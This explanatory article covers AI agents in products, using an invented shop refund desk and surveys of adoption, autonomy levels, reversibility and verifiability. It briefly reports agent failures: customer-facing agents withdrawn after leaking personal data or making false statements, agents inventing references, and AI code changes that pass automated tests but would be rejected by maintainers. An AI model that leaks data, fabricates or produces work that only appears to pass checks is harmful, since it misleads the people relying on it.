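# When to let AI agents act on their own: bounded tasks, escalation and the limits of autonomy

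## What does it mean for software to act as an agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that affect something outside itself. The tools may be a web browser, a company's order database, an email account or a payment system, and each use of a tool is called a tool call. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a system that reads and produces text. A chatbot that only drafts a polite reply to a complaint is not an agent in this sense, but the same model becomes one when it is given access to the order records and the payment system and told to settle the complaint.

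Definitions of an AI agent vary a good deal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the 1970s, when computer scientists adopted the term, and find that it continues among today's leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. The best-known textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so it would include a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven such definitions and found that all of them include some freedom from outside direction, an effect on an environment and the pursuit of goals. The related phrase "agentic AI" often means something larger.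 The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* applies it to systems of several coordinated agents that work on open-ended objectives for long periods.

### Commands and outcomes

Most software follows commands. An employee on a shop's support desk opens an order, clicks "refund", types an amount and confirms, and the software responds to each action in a way that a programmer fixed in advance. With an agent, the employee no longer chooses each step but states an outcome, such as "settle this complaint under our refund rules", and the software chooses the steps.

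The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen called this second style "intent-based outcome specification". In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, Nielsen (2023) contrasted it with the command-based style that has dominated since about 1964, when time-sharing first let a user and a computer take turns. Taking turns lets the user see the result of each command and change course before giving the next. Someone who states only an outcome gives that up, and Nielsen warned that people who don't know how a result came about will find it harder to correct.

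Nielsen's *Intent by Discovery* divides a usable instruction into the desired outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and a "delegation boundary" that fixes what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" leaves out the budget, the meetings that cannot move, and whether the software may buy tickets or only list options. A person who delegates in this way supervises the software instead of operating it.

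### A refund desk, and one turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop adds an agent to its support software. The agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month. Most are for about $40, and a few are for about $2,000.

Most of the shop's software does not change. The payment ledger is an ordinary database that records each payment once and rejects a refund larger than the original charge. The refund rules, such as the number of days a customer has to return an item, are a written policy that the shop's managers edit, with the checkable parts in code. Customer records are in their own tables with their own access controls. The new part reads a customer's message, works out what happened, decides which records to consult, and chooses whether to pay, decline or ask for help. We call a product like this agent-shaped software: it has a conventional core, and an agent performs some tasks from a stated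 outcome.

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The agent handles the message through the same mechanism that Bolin (2026) described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

1. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a text containing the goal, the shop's instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's message.
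2. The model reads this text and works out a plan: check the order, check the rule on damaged goods, then decide.
3. The model produces a request for a tool call, in this case a lookup of the order.
4. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text: delivered four days ago, $40 paid, no earlier refund.
5. The model reads the longer text and continues. It requests the rule on damaged goods, then a refund of $40, then sees the ledger's confirmation.
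6. The model produces a message to a person in place of another tool call, and the loop ends.

The number of rounds isn't fixed beforehand, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. Its last message can be a question rather than a report of success. If the customer's photo shows a different kettle from the one on the order, the agent can pass the case to an employee. This is called escalation, which means that an agent hands a decision to a person because it is uncertain or lacks the authority to decide. Developers usually also add simpler stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds.

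The model only produces text that names a tool and an amount, and conventional code then carries out the request or rejects it. The shop can therefore cap refunds in both the model's instructions and the payment code, but only the cap in the code holds when the model misreads its instructions. Codex also uses both kinds of limit. Its model receives a written description of which folders it may change and when to ask, and a sandbox (a confined area of the computer) separately restricts the commands it runs. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers need their own safeguards.

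A product can use a language model without being an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers set the path and the model fills in particular steps. A refund workflow might use a model to sort each message into "damaged", "late" or "unwanted" and leave the rest to fixed code. Anthropic advised developers to prefer the simplest arrangement that works and to use agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. An agent is hardly needed to refund a cracked kettle, but one might be needed when two people paid for a gift and only half of it arrived.

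### What an agent can do, what it can reach, and how far it works alone

An agent's power and its autonomy are separate qualities, though people often treat them as one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) illustrate the difference with two examples in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. Another agent has many tools and can do much more, but its autonomy is low because it keeps asking its user for feedback before it continues.

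Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, which makes it a choice about the product. They call the range of actions available to the agent its agency, and this depends mostly on its tools. Capability is separate from both and covers what the agent is able to do, including how well it performs with the tools it has. Designers can make a very capable model consult the user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, narrow job.

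Usage data from Anthropic are consistent with the idea that autonomy and capability can change independently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the growth was smooth across new model releases. If capability alone had driven the increase, a jump would be expected at each release, so Anthropic inferred that other factors contributed, including users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks. The company notes that running time is a rough proxy for autonomy, because a better model may also finish sooner.

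The range of actions available to an agent should have its own scale, such as the one in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026). At the lowest level, a model reasons over text it is given. The next levels are safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record. The highest level is changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. Safin and Balta add that a person's approval does not change how reversible an action is. For example, a refund is just as hard to recover when an employee has approved it.

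Permission is what the people answerable for an agent allow it to do, and under what oversight, whatever its capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats it as an organisation's decision about how much accountability to take on. The shop can withhold permission to pay a $2,000 claim for a camera even if the refund agent is able to judge the claim.

Permission is easiest to state for a bounded task, which has a stated goal, a limited set of allowed actions and resources, a test of success and conditions for stopping. The refund agent's goal is to settle each request under the refund rules. It may read the order and the customer's messages, write to that customer, and refund that order up to a ceiling of $100. Any other ceiling between the two clusters of amounts would also separate them. The agent succeeds if the ledger and the customer's order agree with the rules. It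 stops when it has settled the request, used up its allowed tool calls, or reached a decision that an employee must make. The instruction "Keep our customers happy", given to the same agent with the same tools, sets none of these limits.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort autonomy into five levels, each defined by what is left for the user to do. To keep everything else constant, they imagine the same agent handling the same request at every level. The agent uses one model and can browse the web, run code and write documents. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

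At level 1 the user is an **operator**. The user decides to begin with a web search, and the agent suggests queries. The user reads reports and asks for summaries of some of them, then downloads data and writes the analysis while the agent suggests code completions. The user does all the planning, and the agent takes only actions the user has requested or approved.

At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they split the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis, and both write in a shared document. If the agent starts looping or inventing references, the user can take over that piece of work immediately.

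At level 3, the user is a **consultant**, who gives advice but no longer does the work. The agent proposes the plan and revises it when the user objects. It asks the user which strands of the literature to pursue and whether the references look reliable. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work.

At level 4 the user becomes an **approver**. Before the agent starts, the user can specify when it must ask for approval, for instance whenever a login screen appears. The agent then displays its plan without inviting comment, picks its own datasets, and comes back when it needs a password, an access key or a sign-off. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent chooses short bullet points itself and asks for a yes or no.

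At level 5, the user is an **observer**, who sends the request and receives a finished report with code and charts. When the agent meets an obstacle, it tries again or works around it. The user can read the activity log, but their only control is an emergency off-switch.

Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles, through later human-factors research, to the car industry's levels of self-driving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels into a scale for agents that runs from no autonomy to full autonomy.

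"State the outcome, approve the escalations" describes level 4, where the user sets a goal and hears from the agent only when it is blocked or an action needs approval. An agent that also asks about the user's preferences is at level 3. The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is less clear, because Safin and Balta adapt the same five levels and place at level 5 a supervisor who reviews exceptions flagged by an automated check. This resembles approving escalations, but a level 4 agent waits for the approver's answer before taking the action, while a level 5 observer may read about it afterwards.

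Safin and Balta also distinguish escalation from a checkpoint, which is a pause at a fixed step however well the work is going. If the shop made an employee review every refund before payment, that would be a checkpoint, and it would mean 1,000 reviews a month. Escalation interrupts only the requests that are out of the ordinary, so it depends on the agent's ability to recognise them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found that most span several. It placed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. It placed HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is designing an agent and at level 5 once that agent is responding to events by itself. It therefore makes more sense to assign a level to a task than to a product. In the invented shop, the same model reads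 every request, but a $40 request that fits the rules is paid without an employee's involvement, while a $2,000 request waits for an employee.

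## Why would ordinary products start to act as agents, and how far has this gone?

People who know what they want from a program still have to work out which screens, fields and buttons will produce it. The case for building agents into ordinary products starts from this complaint, which Mozilla.ai makes in *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*. For example, a manager who wants to explain a business plan spends hours arranging slides, and a sales team that wants to know how its deals are going spends its time logging calls. Mozilla.ai expects the most vulnerable products, even good products, to be those with the widest gap between what users want and what the interface makes them do.

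Microsoft's *From apps to agents* uses the example of a purchase order. An employee who needs one today uses several tools and coordinates approvals from several teams, and much of the difficulty is knowing where to go next. With an agent, the employee only says that a project needs a purchase order. The agent then applies the procurement rules, requests approvals and updates the records. Microsoft sells office software and the platforms for running agents on top of it, so it gains if customers accept this argument, which it supports with examples rather than measurements.

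Another argument for agents is that they can handle cases programmers did not foresee. Conventional code handles only what someone has expressed as consistent rules over fixed categories. If the shop's return form offers only "damaged", "late" and "unwanted", the half-delivered gift fits none of them. A model that can read the customer's message doesn't need a category for it in advance. Robotic process automation, an older method that repeats a person's clicks through a set sequence of screens, is similarly rigid. It needs frequent reconfiguration when websites change their layout, according to research reviewed in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026). The same review describes agents as more adaptable to changing screens, though possibly more expensive to run on large volumes of work.

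Some advocates go further and cite what machine-learning researchers call the bitter lesson. General methods that improve with more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on hand-written human expertise, for example in chess. Fixed workflows are also written-down expertise, so these advocates expect general agents to overtake them too. The analogy fits some software better than others. A chess program's hand-written rules were only a means of winning, so nobody needed them once another method won more often. But the shop wants its ledger to be rigid, so that it rejects an excessive refund however persuasive the request is.

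Agents may also use parts of a program that people ignore. Microsoft argues that most organisations pay for features that few or none of their employees use, and that agents will find them. In its example, one of its finance managers gave the Copilot assistant a messy Excel dataset and asked for a table by product. The first version covered the full year, so the manager asked for fiscal quarters. Copilot added a column to the source data that assigned every row to a quarter, then rebuilt the table. This single success, chosen by the seller, is evidence that an agent can operate such features, but it doesn't show how often agents get them wrong. Unused features also carry a risk, because nobody has had much reason to check who can reach them. If the support software can export every customer's address, an agent might use that function even though no employee has ever found it.

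### Agents at the edges, fixed code in the middle

These arguments favour agents more in some parts of a product than in others. Agents suit intake, where somebody has to turn free text or a photograph into a record, and exceptions that no rule covers. They also suit work that crosses several systems, such as comparing the shop's order with a courier's tracking page and a bank's notice of a disputed charge, because programmers rarely write a connection for every combination of systems.

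Companies that make workflow software have begun to add agents to their products. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes platforms on which trained staff assemble a process from ready-made blocks. Many of these platforms now include blocks that call an agent to draft a reply to a customer's email, summarise a message or route it to the responsible employee. The rest of the process stays as the staff arranged it.

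A ledger must return the same answer every time, and a permission check is worthless if a well-written message can bypass it. Microsoft therefore keeps applications as the authoritative stores of data ("systems of record") and has them enforce business rules and permissions, while the agent decides which of their functions to use.

The same Microsoft article describes business logic moving out of individual applications and into a shared reasoning layer above them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that applications enforce the rules. For refunds, the shop could divide the work between the agent and the application. An agent can reasonably work out which rule covers a half-delivered gift. The shop could then keep one written policy for all its sales channels, but the $100 ceiling should stay in the payment code.

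### Would the application disappear?

A bolder version of the argument is that agents will replace the application altogether. Mozilla.ai calls agents that click through existing programs a "bridge" and expects them to give way to products built around a structured description of the work. A product launch, for example, would be one object with its goals, owners, risks and decisions, and software would generate the slide deck, task board and memo from it.

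*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex, compares the adoption of agents to the electrification of factories. Many factories at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left everything else in place. The larger gains came only when firms rearranged the factory floor around small motors, which took decades. If the parallel holds, agents will eventually be able to do more than they can when added to an unchanged application.

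Even so, Mozilla.ai's version keeps a lot of conventional software, including validators that check whether a change is coherent and safe, and a display that shows people what has changed so they can approve it. Microsoft argues that interfaces will remain because people need somewhere to review work and hand it over. An employee who approves a $2,000 refund has to see the order, the photographs and the payment history, and a good screen for this would look much like the old application. The part of the interface used for entering commands is the most likely to shrink.

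Coding agents are changing what organisations buy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Coding agents often build ordinary programs, so these organisations may have replaced a supplier but still be using a conventional application. Microsoft, which sells such products, objects that maintaining a home-made customer database takes time from the work that gives a company its edge.

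### The case for fixed software

Fixed software is cheaper to run than an agent, gives the same result each time and is easier to audit. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) gives rough figures comparing three ways of running a task by how repeatable they are and how many tokens they use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and suppliers charge for them. The last column applies the comparison to the invented shop.

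| How the task runs | Repeatability | Tokens used | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reason within set limits, with fixed checkpoints | about 50% | 10,000–50,000 | Settling a complaint about a half-delivered gift |
| Fixed steps, with a model used only to interpret or classify | about 90% | 1,000–5,000 | Labelling a message "damaged", after which code applies the rule |
| Code only | 100% | none | Refunding an order that the customer cancelled before dispatch |

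If each request uses this many tokens, an agent that handles all 1,000 of the shop's monthly requests uses between 10 and 50 million. If 900 of the requests are simple enough for the middle row and the agent handles only the other 100, the total falls to between 1.9 and 9.5 million, about a fifth as much.

A model can also write the fixed software. In *Compiled AI* (2026), it generates code for a task once, and the code then runs without the model. In a test on 400 function-calling tasks, generating the code used 9,600 tokens and running it used none. *Progressive Crystallization* instead extracts the steps from logs of agents' successful runs and turns them into a workflow that needs no model.

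In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), code sets the procedure and calls the model only for particular jobs within it. This reduced violations of the task's constraints by 96%. It also helps auditors, because a programmer can find the cause of a failed run by reading the code. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are still better for open-ended tasks, and the advantage of its method grows as the procedure becomes better defined.

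Running costs also matter less when the alternative is a highly paid person. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners with 86 deployed or pilot systems between April and November 2025. Teams that chose costly models considered the expense negligible compared with the pay of the medical professionals or senior engineers whose time the agents saved. Among practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. This figure probably overstates the preference for agents, because the sample includes only systems that reached at least a pilot and so leaves out teams that tried an agent and went back to fixed code.

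The objection to agents is therefore strong for routine work but weak for exceptions. Developers might sensibly let an agent handle an unfamiliar kind of request until the pattern is clear, then write code to handle it. The agent's share of the work would shrink over time unless new exceptions kept arriving.

### How many organisations use agents

Tinkoff and colleagues report on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents beyond experiments and pilots in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, 22% said the same, almost unchanged from a year earlier, and 41% said their organisation used no agents at all. Pooling the 595 respondents from large organisations with the 1,035 from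 smaller ones gives an overall share of roughly 29% scaling agents.

Use within any one part of a business is lower still, with only 12% of respondents reporting scaled agents in IT, the leading function. The share of respondents who credited AI of any kind with some effect on their organisation's operating profit was 37%, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

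Several surveys suggest that many projects disappoint. Gartner (2026) asked 782 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations about their AI projects in late 2025. Only 28% of the uses they described fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, while 20% failed outright. These figures cover all kinds of AI, but agents that manage workflows within and between systems were among the most frequently observed failures. This weakens the product argument, because work across several systems is one of the things agents are supposed to do best. Gartner found that failure was most common when leaders expected the tools to do more than they reliably could in complex, unpredictable operations.

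Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries about customer-facing agents (*Production is where the real story starts*, 2026). Of the organisations that had deployed one, 74% had withdrawn or shut one down because of a governance failure. The most common reason was leaked personal data (31%), followed by false statements or damage to the brand (21%). Sinch asked only whether this had ever happened, so a company that withdrew one agent for a day counts the same as a company that gave up on agents.

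The rate was higher, at 81%, among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch thinks these organisations monitor their agents better and notice failures that others miss. They may also run more agents, which would give them more chances to withdraw one.

Willingness to let agents act without a person's review may have fallen recently. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports a VentureBeat poll of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% said they already allowed some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered, and the poll doesn't separate organisations that already allow such changes from those that only plan to.

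### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of usage records to study how people run agents. In the first, Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but these are overwhelmingly software work. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other businesses use to build products on its models. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine only one call at a time and had no reliable way to join calls into sessions. Because of privacy rules, Anthropic's model Claude classified the material and staff did not read it.

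The median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The near-doubling mentioned earlier applies only to the longest stretch in every thousand. Those stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the number of users was doubling.

People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all of Claude Code's actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

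Other explanations also fit the figures. Claude Code's default setting at the time required approval of every action, so part of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions have kept using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic does not know whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

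On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, for example an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because, in its manual checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none but was nearly always correct when it found no involvement. At least 27% of calls therefore showed no sign of a person, although customers may have reviewed the results later without Anthropic being able to see it. Involvement was 87% for goals as simple as editing a line of code and 67% for complex ones such as writing a compiler, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

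Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Because coding agents make many small calls, a sample of calls overstates their share of agents in use. Anthropic also could not distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Many of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests, and it could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

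### Do people hold agents back too much?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest stretches of autonomous work grew smoothly, which suggests that existing models were already capable of more. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also mentions outside estimates of how long a task agents can complete, but these count the hours a person would need and cannot be compared directly with an agent's running time.

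The claim is plausible for coding, but short stretches of work are weak evidence that people are holding agents back, because many users may have had small jobs. The gap also isn't necessarily a mistake. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the deployed agents they surveyed took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that organisations deliberately gave up some capability to keep control and reliability. The shop could likewise have good reasons to keep an employee on $2,000 refunds even after its agent learned to judge them well. Anthropic's records of how much autonomy people granted don't establish the right amount.

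The results also may not carry over to other fields. Anthropic points out that people can test software and review it before release, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In coding, then, people largely state an outcome and leave the steps to the agent, although they usually come back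 with further instructions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to around ten actions.

Each instruction led to more actions when the user understood the task, about twelve for an expert and about five for a novice. The model rated people's expertise at the task in hand, so an accountant who knew exactly which reconciliation rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without being able to program.

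Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, while people at intermediate level or above had them in 28% to 33%. Being a programmer mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified successes 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

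These results bear on the promise that users will only need to say what they want. A person who can't describe a good result precisely, or recognise a bad one, seems to get much less from an agent. But a session that went well could have made its user look more expert, because the model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts and judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse. Anthropic compared similar tasks in the same month to reduce other differences, but it could not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

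During the study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. OpenAI has seen a similar spread beyond programming. Its *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in June. About 20% of them were knowledge workers outside software development, a group that was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

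Most people who use OpenAI's products still don't use its agent, Codex. Johnston and colleagues looked at everyone who had been active on ChatGPT or Codex during a 28-day period up to June 2026. Fewer than 1% of users with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts. These figures slightly understate the use of agents, because ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code.

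People who adopted Codex gave it larger tasks over time. In December 2025, 2.1% of its individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated these times from the text of the requests, so the figures measure what people asked for, not what Codex completed.

OpenAI's own employees have gone much further. At some point during one week in June, nearly 29% of them had five or more Codex agents running at once, whereas about two thirds of outside users never ran more than one. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, suggest that its staff may show how people elsewhere will use agents once the obstacles are small. But they caution that OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for agents, with no limits on usage, strong support from management and employees who know the models well.

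## Which properties of a task decide how much autonomy it should get?

Before a team decides how much autonomy to give an agent, it has to decide whether the task needs one. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that the team settle this in writing before choosing a design. Their document, the Agency Justification Record, has six criteria, and a strong candidate for an agent meets most of them:

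1. Nobody can reliably fix the number or order of the steps in advance.
2. The work depends on ordinary language or ambiguous observations, which fixed rules handle badly.
3. The task requires actions in outside systems and not only the writing of text.
4. Success criteria or intermediate checks can reveal that the work is going wrong before it does harm.
5. The team can limit the harm, for example through reversible actions, approvals or caps on how fast the agent works.
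6. The team can name a measurable advantage over a simpler method, with a threshold and a plan for measuring it.

The sixth criterion stops a team from building an agent first and justifying it afterwards. At the refund desk, the managers might require the agent to halve the wait for customers with unusual requests without making more mistaken refunds than employees did.

Any of four conditions rules out an agent, however many criteria the task meets: a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, nobody can verify the outcome, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents only because the design looks neat.

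Arora and colleagues' first example, a system that coordinates discharges from a hospital ward, meets all six criteria. One agent compares medication lists in hospital and pharmacy records, another deals with insurers and outpatient bookings, a third drafts instructions for the patient, and a coordinating agent directs them. Exceptions are common, and much of the information is in clinical notes and insurers' letters. Staff can see which medication conflicts remain open, and no discharge is final until a clinician signs it. The team commits to cutting delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

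The other example is an agent that would compare proposed code changes with a team's style rules and post comments. It meets the criteria on checks and limited harm because a developer looks at each comment before it appears. But the steps are predictable, the material is structured, the agent would read only one repository, and the expected gain is small, so Arora and colleagues recommend a single prompted model instead.

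So the dangerous system gets agents rather than the harmless one. That is reasonable for deciding whether an agent is worth its complexity, but it fits poorly with the rule against high-stakes actions, because a bad hospital discharge can injure a patient. The hospital case satisfies that rule only because a clinician takes the dangerous step. The rule makes more sense applied to what the agent does by itself than to the whole task. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners about the record but have not yet tested it on real projects.

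### How bad a mistake would be, and whether anyone can undo it

Once a task needs an agent, how closely people should supervise the agent depends on the task's properties. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. Much of the proposal concerns future markets in which agents hire other agents and people, but the characteristics apply equally to a single agent handling refunds. Six matter most here: criticality, reversibility, verifiability, uncertainty, contextuality and subjectivity.

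Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. The size of a payment is only a rough guide to it. A wrong $40 refund costs the shop $40, but telling a customer that a kettle with faulty wiring is safe to use involves no payment and could lead to a fire. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates factors that make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data and the power to change records, from factors that make it more likely, such as complex tasks and loose instructions.

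Reversibility is how far people can undo an action's effects. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article on automating software security, calls it the most important property of an action because it limits the harm an error does. However, undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. Suppose the refund agent marks the cracked kettle for replacement, and the changed record prompts the warehouse to ship a new one. An employee who notices the mistake the next day can restore the record in seconds, but the parcel is already on its way. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it has created an obligation such as a sale.

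Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring things exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the power to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The kettle example fails the last requirement because the warehouse acted on the record. The paper also sorts actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each.

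| Class | Can people undo it? | Suggested policy | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changed | Act alone | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note that nobody has used |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand | Booking a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
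| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Paying the wrong customer, who must agree to return the money |
| R4, irreversible | No | Never act alone | Sending one customer's address to another |

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing an agent's changes work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions kept both the correction and the later work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. These were small tests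 on artificial files, so they show that recovery can fail in these ways but not how often it does.

People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools, labeling 62% "no effect" and 21% irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, the new rating matched the draft for only 75 and was more cautious for 67. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An organization that labels its own tools should write these assumptions down.

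*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a developer can always return an agent to an earlier point by deleting part of its context, but that the outside world stays as the agent left it. Tools for undoing those outside effects appear to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the shop later finds that a delivery record was wrong, an employee can then look up every refund that relied on it.

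### How easily anyone can check the result

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues contrast a mathematical proof, which software can check, with open-ended research, which needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. If a result takes too much work to check or is too subjective, they would split the task into smaller parts until each one can be checked.

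This advice is sound only if the check covers what people care about. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI agents fix real faults in open-source programs and automated tests grade the result. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of such programs review 296 code changes written by AI. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and many rejected changes had basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The study covered only three projects, and its agents are now several generations old. A better agent would probably narrow the gap, but automated tests would still cover only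 what somebody thought to test.

The refund desk has the same problem, because code can check that an order exists and that the refund doesn't exceed the payment, but not whether the kettle was cracked when it arrived.

The type of task is a poor guide to how easy it is to check. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) compares rewriting part of a payment system with automating documentation. The payment work can support more autonomy, even though it sounds riskier, if it has strong tests, separate reviewers and a clean way to undo changes, while the documentation has no agreed source of truth to check against.

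### Unclear goals, private data and matters of taste

In Tomašev and colleagues' list, uncertainty covers doubt about the inputs, the environment and the chance of success. A vague goal adds to it. For example, if two people paid for a gift and only half of it arrived, the agent may get the facts right and still not know whom the shop wants to refund.

The schemes conflict over ambiguous tasks. Under the Agency Justification Record, unpredictable steps and messy information are reasons to use an agent. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, gives poorly structured work the lowest level of autonomy and restricts it further when an error would be serious. So the qualities of a task that make an agent useful are also reasons to supervise it closely. One way to reconcile the two schemes is to separate investigating from deciding. The agent can read the messages, compare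 the payments and work out what happened to the gift, and an employee can then choose whom to refund.

Contextuality is how much background a task needs and how sensitive that background is. An agent that needs a customer's full history can leak more than one that needs only an order number. IMDA adds that the risk grows if the agent keeps sensitive data in memory between sessions. When Anthropic had a model score groups of similar tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, retrieving patients' medical records was among the riskiest, with an average of 4.4. A scheme based only on reversibility would let an agent retrieve those records freely, because looking up a record changes nothing.

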